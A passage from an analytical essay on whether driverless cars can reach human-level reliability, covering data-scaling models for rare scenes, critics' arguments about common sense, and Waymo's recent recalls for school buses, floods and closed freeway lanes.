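A scene that is ten times rarer now needs 100 times as much data, whereas the ideal learner needed only ten times as much. Under this requirement, the Zipf calculation gives an unlearned share that falls as *T*^(−(*b*−1)/(2*b*)), so the exponent is half what it was before. It drops from 0.5 to 0.25 when *b* = 2, and from 0.2 to 0.1 when *b* = 1.25.

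### How far the derivation carries over to cars

The algebra is easy to follow, and the halving is plausible for the model as described, but the result depends too heavily on that model.

The most important assumption in Hutter's model is that the labels of rare scenes can be set independently at random, so learning one doesn't help the network with any other. On real roads, some learning surely transfers. A car that has learned to steer round a sofa has probably learned something about steering round a mattress. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with data that a small set of rules generates in layers. With such data, the error stays high until the network has enough examples to work out the rules, then falls steeply. The number of examples needed grows as *v* × *m*^*L*, where *v* is the number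 of symbols, *m* the number of ways to expand each one and *L* the number of layers. With 10 symbols, four expansions into pairs and three layers, that is on the order of 640 examples, although the rules can generate more than 160,000 different cases. Driving presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, but if some of the rules are themselves rare, the problem of rare cases recurs with the rules.

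Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go too far when they also describe the slow learning as a fundamental "information-theoretic" limit, because such a limit would apply to any learner with the same data. Hutter also studied noisy labels and found that they add an error term that doesn't depend on the tail, but leave the Zipf exponent unchanged. Hutter's learner keeps a separate record for each situation, so label noise in the common scene doesn't affect what it has stored about the rare ones. In Mobileye's network, the scenes share parameters. The halving therefore results from one training method on one kind of network, and a better method could avoid it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) likewise identifies the shortage of data on rare cases as the main obstacle to accuracy, ahead of noise in the labels.

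Two details of the derivation further weaken the 1/*p*² estimate. First, the paper's formula implies that noise matters only for scenes rarer than about 1/*d*, since for more common scenes, seeing the scene once takes more data than overcoming the noise. If *d* is 1,000, a scene that appears once in a million examples needs about a billion examples, which is still a lot but a thousandth of the trillion that 1/*p*² alone suggests. Second, in the paper's solution for its network, the parts that handle rare scenes output zero whenever the common scene appears, so they get no correction from those examples and the noise would stop reaching them. The noise estimate therefore seems to describe training before the network has separated the scenes, and the paper doesn't show how long that stage lasts.

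Real driving networks have many layers, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the problem compounds from layer to layer. It might, but they offer no proof or experiment, and more layers also allow a network to reuse what it has learned. Their article ends by pointing readers to Meteor, Mobileye's own method for avoiding the problem. A company with an alternative to sell has a reason to pick a model in which data collection alone does badly, and the article's conclusion depends mostly on the choice of model.

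Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mistakenly write that, under the "Chinchilla law" for large language models, error falls with an exponent below 0.1. That figure comes from an earlier OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who fitted the total error. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who described the Chinchilla model in 2022, subtracted the part of the error that no amount of data can remove, and their fitted exponent for data is about 0.28. Cutting error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times the data at an exponent of 0.1, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate, but about 14 million times at 0.28. Neither exponent can be converted into a failure rate for a car, because both describe how fast a program improves at predicting the next piece of ordinary text.

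They also call *b* = 2 a moderate tail "like natural language", but Hutter puts word counts close to *b* = 1. This error weakens their own case, because the tail is heavier near *b* = 1 and learning is therefore slower.

### What one more nine costs

If failures fall as *T*^(−*a*), where *a* is the *scaling exponent*, each additional nine takes 10^(1/*a*) times as much data. The last two columns of the table give the tail that would produce each exponent, first for the ideal learner and then for Mobileye's network.

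| Scaling exponent | Data for one nine | Data for two nines | *b*, if one sighting is enough | *b*, in Mobileye's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | lighter than any Zipf tail | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 2 | out of reach |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 100 million times | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Waymo has recorded 271.3 million rider-only miles. At 4 million miles a week, reaching ten times that total would take about 12 years, 100 times about 130 years, and 10,000 times about 13,000 years. These aren't forecasts, because Waymo's fleet is growing and its engineers also use simulation. If a company expects its failure rate to fall with the 0.5 power of data but the exponent is 0.25, it will need 10,000 times the data, rather than 100 times, to cut that rate tenfold. It needs a reasonably accurate measurement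 of the exponent before it can claim that only engineering work is left.

### The march of nines

People who have run driving programs describe the work required quite differently. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same work comes from an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which he called the process a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. He recalled that he had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the product was very close. In his five years or so at Tesla, he said, the team got through two or three nines, and there were more to go.

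He was recalling the number and was openly unsure of it. If it is right, each nine takes about two years, and the four nines that Tesla described in 2015 would take seven to ten years, which is a long time but one that a company can budget for.

If the supply of data grows exponentially, this is consistent with the table, where each nine takes many times more data than the one before. At an exponent of 0.5, a nine takes 100 times the data, or about 6.6 doublings. If the data doubles every year, each nine takes about 6.6 years, as long as the doubling continues. To get a nine every two years, the data would have to double about every three and a half months. At an exponent of 0.25, the same pace would require the data to double about every eight weeks.

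A carmaker can sustain growth like this for a while, because its customers pay for the cars that record the data and each new model year adds more cars. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a fixed budget can process more recordings every year. But once the fleet stops growing, the data increases by the same amount each year. With an exponent of 0.5, a system that reaches one nine at the end of year one then reaches the next in year 100. Each nine therefore takes the same amount of work only during such growth, which isn't guaranteed to continue.

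Changing the method can also keep the work per nine constant. In five years, engineers can redesign a network, label data differently or add new sensors, and each change could start a new and steeper curve. We can't tell from Karpathy's experience how much of the progress came from new methods and how much from more data. If most of his nines came from new methods, his record supports a forecast that engineers will keep inventing, which is weaker than a forecast that they already know what to do.

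Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, thinks that a working demo is at best 1% of the work and that reaching the nines needed for a real product takes about 15 years, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a summary of a talk. If the demo were the first nine and each nine took the same amount of work, the product would need at least 100 nines, while human drivers reach about eight even when only deaths count as failures. So either the later nines take more work than the first, or much of the other 99% went into things besides reliability, such as getting the software to respond fast enough and building cars in quantity. Both are probably true.

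### Training on the rare events alone

In Mobileye's model, the network trains on scenes in the proportions in which a car meets them, but engineers can choose other proportions. Liu and Feng (2022) had already analysed this choice in more general terms in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They define the curse as the problem that safety-critical events are so rare that most available data contains little information about them.

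They also argue that the rarity of critical events makes the adjustments in training noisy. They divide driving into critical and normal events, and assume that normal ones contribute nothing to safety on average. An engineer could calculate each adjustment from all the recordings, or from the same recordings with the contributions of normal events set to zero. Both methods give the right answer on average, but the first is much noisier. If critical events are one in a million, its variance is at least a million times as large, and it needs about a million times as many recordings for the same precision.

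The factor of a million depends on normal scenes causing adjustments as large as those from critical scenes. Liu and Feng think this holds especially at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. Later, once the network drives well in normal traffic, normal scenes should cause only tiny adjustments. Mobileye's ambiguous scenes support Liu and Feng's argument, because a scene with two right answers keeps causing large adjustments however well the network has learned it.

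Their remedy is to train only on the critical events. In Mobileye's model, this would remove the random pushes from the common scene, and the number of samples needed would fall back to roughly 1/*p*. Engineers could therefore, in principle, avoid the halved exponent if they can identify the critical events.

Critical moments are hard to pick out of driving data. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs near misses, in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, the minutes before anyone did anything dangerous may contain nothing useful. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, a follow-up that Feng co-wrote, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) address this by training a model to predict how likely a critical event is within a given time. Each stage of training uses data with a higher proportion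 of critical moments. Choosing data carefully seems to help driving models too, since *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work in which adding rare scenarios improved results more than adding random ones.

Selection makes better use of the sightings a company has, but it can't supply a situation that no car has recorded. Simulation can, if someone thinks of the situation or the simulator produces it by chance. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) studies programs that learn from the output of other programs. It shows that if the generated data leaves out everything past rank *k*, the error stops falling once the learner has had about enough samples to meet the situation at rank *k*. With *b* = 2 and a simulator that covers the 1,000 most common situations, that point comes after fewer than 2 million samples. The learner would still fail in about 0.06% of the situations it meets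 on the road, even after billions more scenes from the same simulator.

Liu and Feng judged driverless cars to be well short of human safety when they wrote. Results from Waymo and IIHS have since made that judgment out of date for injury crashes on Waymo's streets, so the curse of rarity didn't prevent large gains. But injury crashes are relatively common. Human drivers have them several hundred times as often as they kill someone, and the curse gets worse as events get rarer.

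### Cost and kind

The models in this section all start from a list of situations and their probabilities, and the content of the situations doesn't affect the result. If one car's rare failures involve 1,000 different objects lying in the road, and another's involve 1,000 scenes in which it has to work out what a person intends, the predicted curve is the same for both as long as the probabilities are the same. The models also assume that the learner masters any situation after enough sightings, so they can't be used to test that assumption, which step 2 of the original argument depends on.

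A scaling exponent stuck at 0.1 would make the next nine of reliability too expensive for anyone to reach, even if every remaining failure were as simple as an unfamiliar sign. But a company can succeed without eliminating every rare failure. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that rare cases will never run out, and that the relevant question is whether engineers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Nobody can calculate a date without knowing the exponent and having an agreed level of risk.

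A smoothly falling curve also wouldn't show that all the failures will eventually go. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 encounters, and one in 100 of those failures comes from situations that more data will never fix. The rate of the other failures falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5. Today the curve would look like a clean power law. After 100 times as much data, the permanent failures would still be only about a tenth of the total, and they would equal the rest only after roughly 10,000 times as much. Engineers would find the permanent failures sooner by plotting a separate curve for each kind of situation.

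## Why the failures that survive may differ in kind

If engineers plotted a separate curve for each kind of failure, some curves would drop soon after work on those failures began, and others would hardly move. Over the years, the failures that are hard to reduce should make up a growing share of those left, because engineers keep removing the rest. This selection effect is a good general reason to doubt step 2, the premise that the remaining failures resemble those already fixed.

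### How repeated fixing changes the mix

Suppose a car has 1,000 types of failure (the numbers are invented). In each round of work, engineers have a 50% chance of fixing any one of 900 easy types, but only a 5% chance of fixing any one of 100 resistant types. After *n* rounds, the average number left is

900 × 0.5ⁿ + 100 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Rounds completed | Easy types left | Resistant types left | Total | Resistant share | Share fixed in the next round |
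|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 46% |
| 1 | 450 | 95 | 545 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 113 | 86 | 198 | 43% | 31% |
| 5 | 28 | 77 | 105 | 73% | 17% |
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 61 | 99% | 6% |

The early rounds go well because nine types in ten are easy. The list shrinks by almost 90% in the first five rounds, but about 61 types remain after ten. A manager who expected the second five rounds to go as well as the first would have forecast about 11. Getting down to 11 takes about 43 rounds, even if the team works as hard as it did at the start.

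The resistant types can start out rare and still make up most of what remains. If only 10 of the 1,000 types were resistant, about seven types would remain after ten rounds, and 86% of those would be resistant. So the argument is a better guide to what the last failures will be like than to how many there will be. A company might be able to route its cars around seven types of trouble, but perhaps not around 61.

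The example assumes that all failure types matter equally, no new ones appear, no fix breaks anything else, and the team never changes its method. Whether a failure is resistant depends on the method, so if someone found one that fixed resistant types half the time, most of them would be gone in a few rounds.

It also assumes that engineers work on every type of failure in every round. In practice they can only work on failures they know about, and they usually start with the common ones. A failure that turns up once in 100 million miles may survive ten years of software releases because nobody has tried to fix it. So some failures survive because they are hard to fix and others because they are rare, and only the hard ones are evidence against step 2.

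Engineers could tell the two apart by counting attempts instead of releases. If all 1,000 types were equally hard, a fifth attempt to fix a failure would succeed as often as a first, about 46% of the time. With the mixture in the table, the fifth attempt would succeed only 23% of the time and the eleventh 6%. A declining success rate would show that some failures are harder to fix than others, but not that there are two distinct kinds, because a smooth spread from easy to hard would produce a similar decline.

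### Judging what people want and who is in charge

Selection explains why resistant failures accumulate, but not what makes them resistant. Several critics of driverless cars think these failures are hard to fix because rare scenes call for judgement about what people are doing and which rules apply, while routine driving mostly takes perception and car handling.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* while much of the industry was promising driverless cars by 2020. He took his examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the streets are one-way and too narrow to pass a stopped vehicle. The cameras show a stationary vehicle in every case, but the right response depends on why it is there. A gentle honk will move someone who is texting. It is rude if someone is helping a frail person out of a car at the care home, and useless if a delivery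 driver is inside a building getting a signature. It's better to wait behind a delivery truck, but the best plan behind a garbage truck is to take the first side street, because the truck will stop again every few yards.

Brooks added that a car must judge whose directions to follow. It should obey a police officer who waves it through a red light, or onto the sidewalk to get past an obstacle, but probably not the driver of a badly parked truck who makes the same gesture. Brooks suspected that people would end up wanting cars "as intelligent as a human" to handle all this.

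Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's car project in its early years, replied in the comments. He expected simulation of the kind Arnoud described, with a thousand variants of every strange event, to cover most such cases. He thought the self-driving teams already knew about anything an observer could come up with in a few months. Brooks answered that he couldn't see what they disagreed about. All these problems would be solved, he said, but it might take thirty years in his neighbourhood. His essay is therefore mainly about timing, and it supports the idea of a missing capability less than the line about human intelligence suggests.

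Templeton acknowledged that his reply also has a limit, since engineers can simulate only the variations they know how to program. They can easily vary the truck's size and the street's width, but to vary the reason the truck has stopped, they have to reproduce the small signs people use to recognise the reason, such as the tilt of a texting driver's head.

### Conflicting rules

In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that a capability is missing. They divide driving into three levels: sensing and controlling the car, reacting to nearby road users, and taking part in traffic as a social activity with laws, customs and intentions. They call the social level "largely unsolved". They think handling rare scenes depends on reasoning rather than more data, because nobody can collect or even list all such scenes in advance, and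 pattern-matching software becomes unreliable when a scene fits no pattern it has learned.

In one of their examples, an officer at roadworks signals a car to stop while the traffic light is green. A system that ranks officers above lights and lights above the map can work out that the car should stop, without ever having encountered such a scene.

This example is weaker than it looks. An engineer can write down a ranking of three items in an afternoon, and few people would call that a new capability. It is harder to tell an officer from someone else in a bright vest, or a command to this car from a wave to a colleague. More training examples might well help with both.

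Yu and colleagues also mention a ball that rolls into the road, where a careful driver slows down because a child may follow. This seems a better case for reasoning, since the child isn't visible yet. But a network could learn from recordings of drivers to slow down for balls without representing a child at all, so we can't tell from one correct response how the software produced it.

The survey's evidence that reasoning has become the main obstacle is fairly weak. Part of it comes from a 2020 paper on why test drivers took over from the software, which lists causes such as "planning discrepancy". We can learn from that label that the car chose a poor path, but not whether better reasoning or more training examples would have led to a good one. The survey also places current systems at levels of automation where a person must be ready to take over, which leaves out the cars that Waymo runs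 with nobody at the wheel.

### Acting without precedent

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the example of a parade in a 2016 interview. Most drivers have little experience of parades, but they see the crowd and stop and wait. A network trained on individual pedestrians might not recognise the crowd as people. Marcus reprinted these remarks in 2023 in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* and said they still applied almost word for word. He thinks people can work out what an unfamiliar thing is and how it got there, while these systems are "just memorizing things".

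Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, made a similar argument to Tech Brew in February 2026. He compared trying to collect every rare case to playing Pokémon, and said the approach doesn't work very well because new situations keep coming up. A 16-year-old with six hours of driving lessons has seen hardly any of these situations but can reason through them. Olson thinks a company that relies on rote memory needs hundreds of millions of miles, far more than one that models how people behave.

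Olson also distinguished unusual appearances from unusual behaviour. He says that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with odd sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Odd behaviour is harder because interpreting it takes reasoning. Evidence could test this distinction. If it holds, failures caused by unfamiliar objects should become rarer as companies collect data, while failures caused by what people are doing should persist.

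Newly licensed teenagers are an awkward model for a safe driver, though, because they crash far more often than experienced adults. Practice must therefore teach them a lot that they couldn't work out by reasoning.

### Whether common sense can be tested

Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, both call the missing ability common sense. Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019) quotes an essay in which Mitchell imagines coming round a bend and finding something in the road. People drive over a paper bag but swerve around broken glass. They stop for a dog but keep driving towards pigeons, which will fly away. They may drive through a pile of snow but steer around a snowman.

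*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes common sense as a vast store of knowledge about the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen and choose what to do. Mitchell thinks machines would need the basic grasp of space, time, cause and other agents that human infants have, and that nobody yet knows how to provide it. Without it, a network can learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason. In a 2023 column in *Science*, Mitchell recalled a Tesla owner whose car kept braking for no apparent reason at the same place, near a roadside billboard that showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

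But "common sense" doesn't name an ability that anyone can test. Mitchell herself says it has become an umbrella term for whatever today's systems lack. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues for building common sense into AI, but concedes that such arguments don't make clear what it would mean for a system to have it. A critic can then blame every failure on a lack of common sense and attribute every success to memory. If Tesla's engineers fixed the braking by training on a few thousand pictures of billboards, Mitchell could fairly say that the car still lacked any concept of a billboard, but it would be hard to say what failure that would cause next.

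Mitchell also revives a warning from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". The warning applies both to companies that advertise a driving model's "reasoning" and to critics who say it lacks "common sense". It's safer to break common sense into specific tasks, such as telling a snowman from a heap of snow or a real stop sign from a picture of one, and measure each of them. In 2021 Mitchell called it a matter of debate whether more data and larger networks would be enough or something more fundamental was missing.

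### Edge cases that never run out

Koopman argues that rare cases will never run out. Many of his examples are new combinations of ordinary things, so the argument doesn't depend on strange objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right action here depends on whether the pole is attached to the ground. Other combinations require local knowledge, such as the chairs that people in some cities put out to reserve a parking space.

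If 40 features of a scene can each be present or absent, there are about a trillion possible scenes, too many for any fleet to record. But software doesn't need to see every scene if the right action usually depends on only a few features at a time. Forty features form only 780 pairs, and a system that had learned what each pair means could handle most of the trillion scenes. People understand new sentences in much the same way. An endless supply of edge cases therefore doesn't by itself show that a car needs a new capability, which depends much more on whether the software has learned the parts of scenes or memorised whole ones.

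Koopman's definition also makes his claim that edge cases never run out easier to defend than it first appears. He counts anything that training data underrepresents as an edge case, so unless some equipment is faulty, every mistake a driverless car makes is an edge case by definition. His claim is then close to the claim that the car will always make some mistakes, which hardly anyone disputes.

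He makes a bolder claim, that retraining may fail to fix an edge case engineers already know about. He points to Waymo's trouble with school buses and speculates that the cause is the use of networks trained end to end, from camera images to driving. Engineers may struggle to work out which new data will correct an error in such a network. If he is right, these are resistant failures like those in the table, and collecting more examples won't be enough to fix them.

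### One cause behind many failures

A defender of step 2 can reply that rare failures often share a cause, so one fix may cure many of them. Koopman's own team, for example, found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. A child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest would look like unrelated rare cases in an incident log, but one batch of pictures might fix both. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) is a sales pitch for a product built on this idea. According to the company, the product looks for the weakness behind a rare failure and trains the system on it.

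Shared causes could change the invented example completely. Suppose the 100 resistant types come from only four causes, with 25 types each. A team that doesn't know this makes 25 separate attempts per round on what is really one problem, each with a 5% chance of success. If it recognises the common cause and any one success cures the whole group, the chance of curing it in a single round is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The resistant types would then be easier to clear than the easy ones. (This assumes that the 25 attempts are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, making more of them won't help.)

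But a missing ability is also a shared cause. If software can't tell who has authority to direct traffic, it may fail with police officers, road workers, school crossing guards and people helping trucks reverse. Both sides can therefore accept that the rare failures have a few common causes. They disagree about whether those causes are gaps in the data, like the yellow clothing, or missing abilities that no affordable amount of data will supply.

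### People fail in odd situations too

Templeton also pointed out that people handle strange road situations badly all the time, "and we deploy them". Koopman partly agrees. He says everyone eventually meets something new on the road and copes imperfectly, often by slowing down because something feels wrong. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, straining on its hind legs against a cable leash he couldn't see, and he slowed before driving between them.

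A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis is right to compare them with human drivers, and Waymo's injury record on the streets where it operates suggests that a car can be safer than people overall without Koopman's instinct about the dog. But this comparison only measures how safe the car is now. A car could be much safer than a person even if no known method could fix any of its remaining failures.

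Human drivers also make most of their errors independently, whereas every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so many cars can make the same mistake at once. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for confirmation from a person and blocked intersections.

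Failures shared by a whole fleet make past averages less reliable. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from a book by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, illustrates the problem with a trillion numbers. Almost all of them are small, but 1,000 are around 100 trillion, and these bring the average to 100,000. Someone who samples a billion of the numbers has about a 37% chance of missing all the huge ones, and would then conclude with some confidence that the average is about 10,000. Levesque uses the example to criticize what he calls the engineering strategy, in which people handle the most common cases first and stop when they have covered, say, 99.9% of them. His numbers are far too extreme to represent ordinary crashes, each of which can hurt only a limited number of people, but they are a better guide to failures that strike thousands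 of cars at once.

### Knowing when to stop

A car may not need to understand a strange scene if it can recognise that it is lost, stop safely and ask for help. That single ability would replace a long list of others. Koopman considers it a "huge technical challenge" because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in just the situations they haven't learned. The Tesla that braked for a billboard presumably detected a stop sign and had no indication that it needed help.

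Brooks had an encounter of this sort outside his house in November 2025. A FedEx driver was loading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of his truck when an empty Waymo came down the steep street and started to squeeze by. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up, and had to do this three times. He thinks any human driver would have realised the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo eventually sat still for a while, then turned and drove off. Brooks infers that a remote worker had stepped in.

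This is one critic's account, and only Waymo knows what the software had detected. If Brooks read the incident correctly, the fallback worked, but only after three attempts at a manoeuvre that he thought could have injured the FedEx driver, and someone who happened to be standing there prevented it.

### Forecasts that driverless taxis overtook

Some of the critics' older predictions have failed. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. By the start of 2025, he had conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service, eight years ahead of his date. He added that people still helped the cars remotely and that the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

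Brooks has since relaxed what he counts as driverless. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he accepted services with remote help when he judged another of his forecasts, that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He considers that forecast safe because he expects Waymo to be in ten major cities by the end of 2026 and doesn't believe it can grow fivefold in a year. By the same relaxed standard, his 2032 date was wrong, unless the complaint about stopping places is enough to save it.

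Marcus said in 2016 that the brute-force methods behind recent progress in AI couldn't be extended to driving in the streets. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are strong evidence against that, although its engineers add maps and expert knowledge to what the networks learn. In 2023 he wrote that there were no truly self-driving cars yet, because a person was always on hand to help, at least remotely. He could still defend that remark, but the dispute is now about whether to call the cars self-driving.

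The optimists did no better. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts industry executives made by 2017. By his count, none of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 came true.

A car without common sense can provide a useful service if the scenes that require common sense are rare enough and somebody can help with them. The critics seem to have gone wrong by assuming it couldn't. Their claim about the remaining failures may still be right, but hundreds of millions of mostly ordinary miles can't confirm it.

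### The transfer test

Mitchell writes that if a machine has learned something in the human sense, it should be able to use it in a different context. One could test this in driverless cars by checking whether fixing some rare types of failure also reduces other types that the system never trained on.

Engineers could choose 20 rare types that seem to need the same ability, such as recognising who may direct traffic. They would train the software on ten, perhaps including police officers and road workers, and keep the other ten, such as crossing guards, out of the training data. They would compare the failure rate on the untrained types before and after training. They would also need a second copy trained on the same amount of ordinary driving, in case extra training of any kind reduces failures. If the untrained types fail 20% of the time and the engineers want to detect a drop to 10%, they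 need about 200 encounters with each version. That would take 20 million miles of road driving per version at one encounter every 100,000 miles, so the test has to take place in simulation or on a closed track.

The choice of which types to leave out of training largely determines what the test can show. If road workers and crossing guards both wear yellow vests, the software could improve just by learning to recognise vests. Transfer is more convincing between scenes that look different but call for the same judgement, such as from an officer on foot at night to a farmer stopping traffic for sheep.

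If the failure rate on the untrained types falls, and keeps falling as engineers add more trained types, step 2 looks sound for that ability and the shared-causes reply is probably right. If the trained types improve but the untrained types still fail 20% of the time, the method is learning one scene at a time, which is practical only if there are few scenes. Engineers might also see improvement carry over to untrained types only after switching to a new network design. That would be good news for the company, but it would support those who said the old method lacked a capability.

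## What Waymo's remaining failures were

Waymo's recalls give outsiders some idea of which failures remained and how well the fixes worked, though outsiders can't run a transfer test on its software. A *recall* is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. For a driverless car the remedy is often a software update, which Waymo can install without contacting customers because it owns its whole fleet.

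From December 2025 to November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for four problems. Its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and one car pulled into an intersection where a police officer had signalled it to wait. Waymo writes the recall notices and knows its software well, but the notices give the company's own version of the cause.

### School buses

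American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the stop arm folds in. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for the buses, but some then drove on too early.

The cause, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the way. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction.

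Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The company dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. An incident in Atlanta that day, possibly the same one, reached the press. The car approached the bus from a side street, stopped, drove around the front near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

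Engineers found the cause that month while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo sent out the fix ahead of its normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of anyone's way. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 cars, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The next day NHTSA sent a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to help find out how widespread the problem was.

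Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, a period of about seven weeks. The fleet was driving roughly 2 million miles a week, by NHTSA's estimate, which gives

12 citations / 14 million miles ≈ 1 citation per 1.2 million miles.

The cars drove more than 99.9999% of their miles without a citation for passing a stopped school bus. The share of stopped school buses they passed would be a more useful measure, but it depends on how often they encountered one. If a car encountered one every 20,000 miles (an invented figure), the fleet would have encountered 700 in those seven weeks, and the citations alone would imply a failure rate of 1.7%.

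The true rate was probably higher, because an incident leads to a citation only if somebody records it and somebody else acts on it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, although some may have had another cause or fallen outside the seven weeks. In one Austin case, a student was still crossing the street. Government Technology quotes the district's complaint that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended".

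The November fix did not end the problem. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times reports that it did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is also investigating one of them, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026.

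According to Waymo's filing, its engineers were studying an *increased* rate of passing school buses, so the cars presumably passed some before the August release too, for other reasons. The November update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. The cars may have kept passing buses after the update because some of the older causes remained, or because the fix for the newest cause was incomplete. NHTSA is trying to determine which explanation is correct.

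Waymo answers that it has made significant further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If true, that is good evidence. There were about 20 weeks of school from April to early November, and the fleet drove about 80 million miles in them, assuming the 4 million a week that Waymo reported in March. At the old rate, it would have received about 67 citations. By the rule of three, zero in 80 million miles implies a rate below about one in 27 million, which is at least a twentyfold improvement, or more than one nine for this kind of failure. However, the claim is Waymo's own, and a lack of citations doesn't rule out incidents that nobody reported.

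Koopman suspected that the trouble with school buses was hard to fix because engineers can't easily correct a network trained end to end. The recall notice doesn't fit that explanation well, since the cause it gives is a particular feature and a particular change, both of which engineers identified within about a month. His explanation might still apply to the incidents that followed the fix.

### Flooded roads

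On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to get through and slowed the car, but didn't stop it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect, in which the car may slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

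Slowing down is right for a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road would cause rear-end crashes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm on average and driving into deep water does 200. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1 in 200. To apply that rule, the software has to estimate the chance well, which is difficult because depth is hard to judge from the surface, and give the danger enough weight. The recall notice shows that the software detected the hazard, but not whether it misjudged the chance of deep water or gave the danger too little weight.

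On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at more of the times and places where those roads might flood. It described this as an interim measure for all 3,791 cars in the recall and said it was developing a final remedy. NHTSA replied that it would need an amended report describing the final remedy.

The interim limits apparently didn't keep the cars out of every flood. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Pausing service in heavy rain is sensible, but it lowers the failure rate only by limiting when and where the cars drive.

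### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents the following spring in which its cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved its tracking of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

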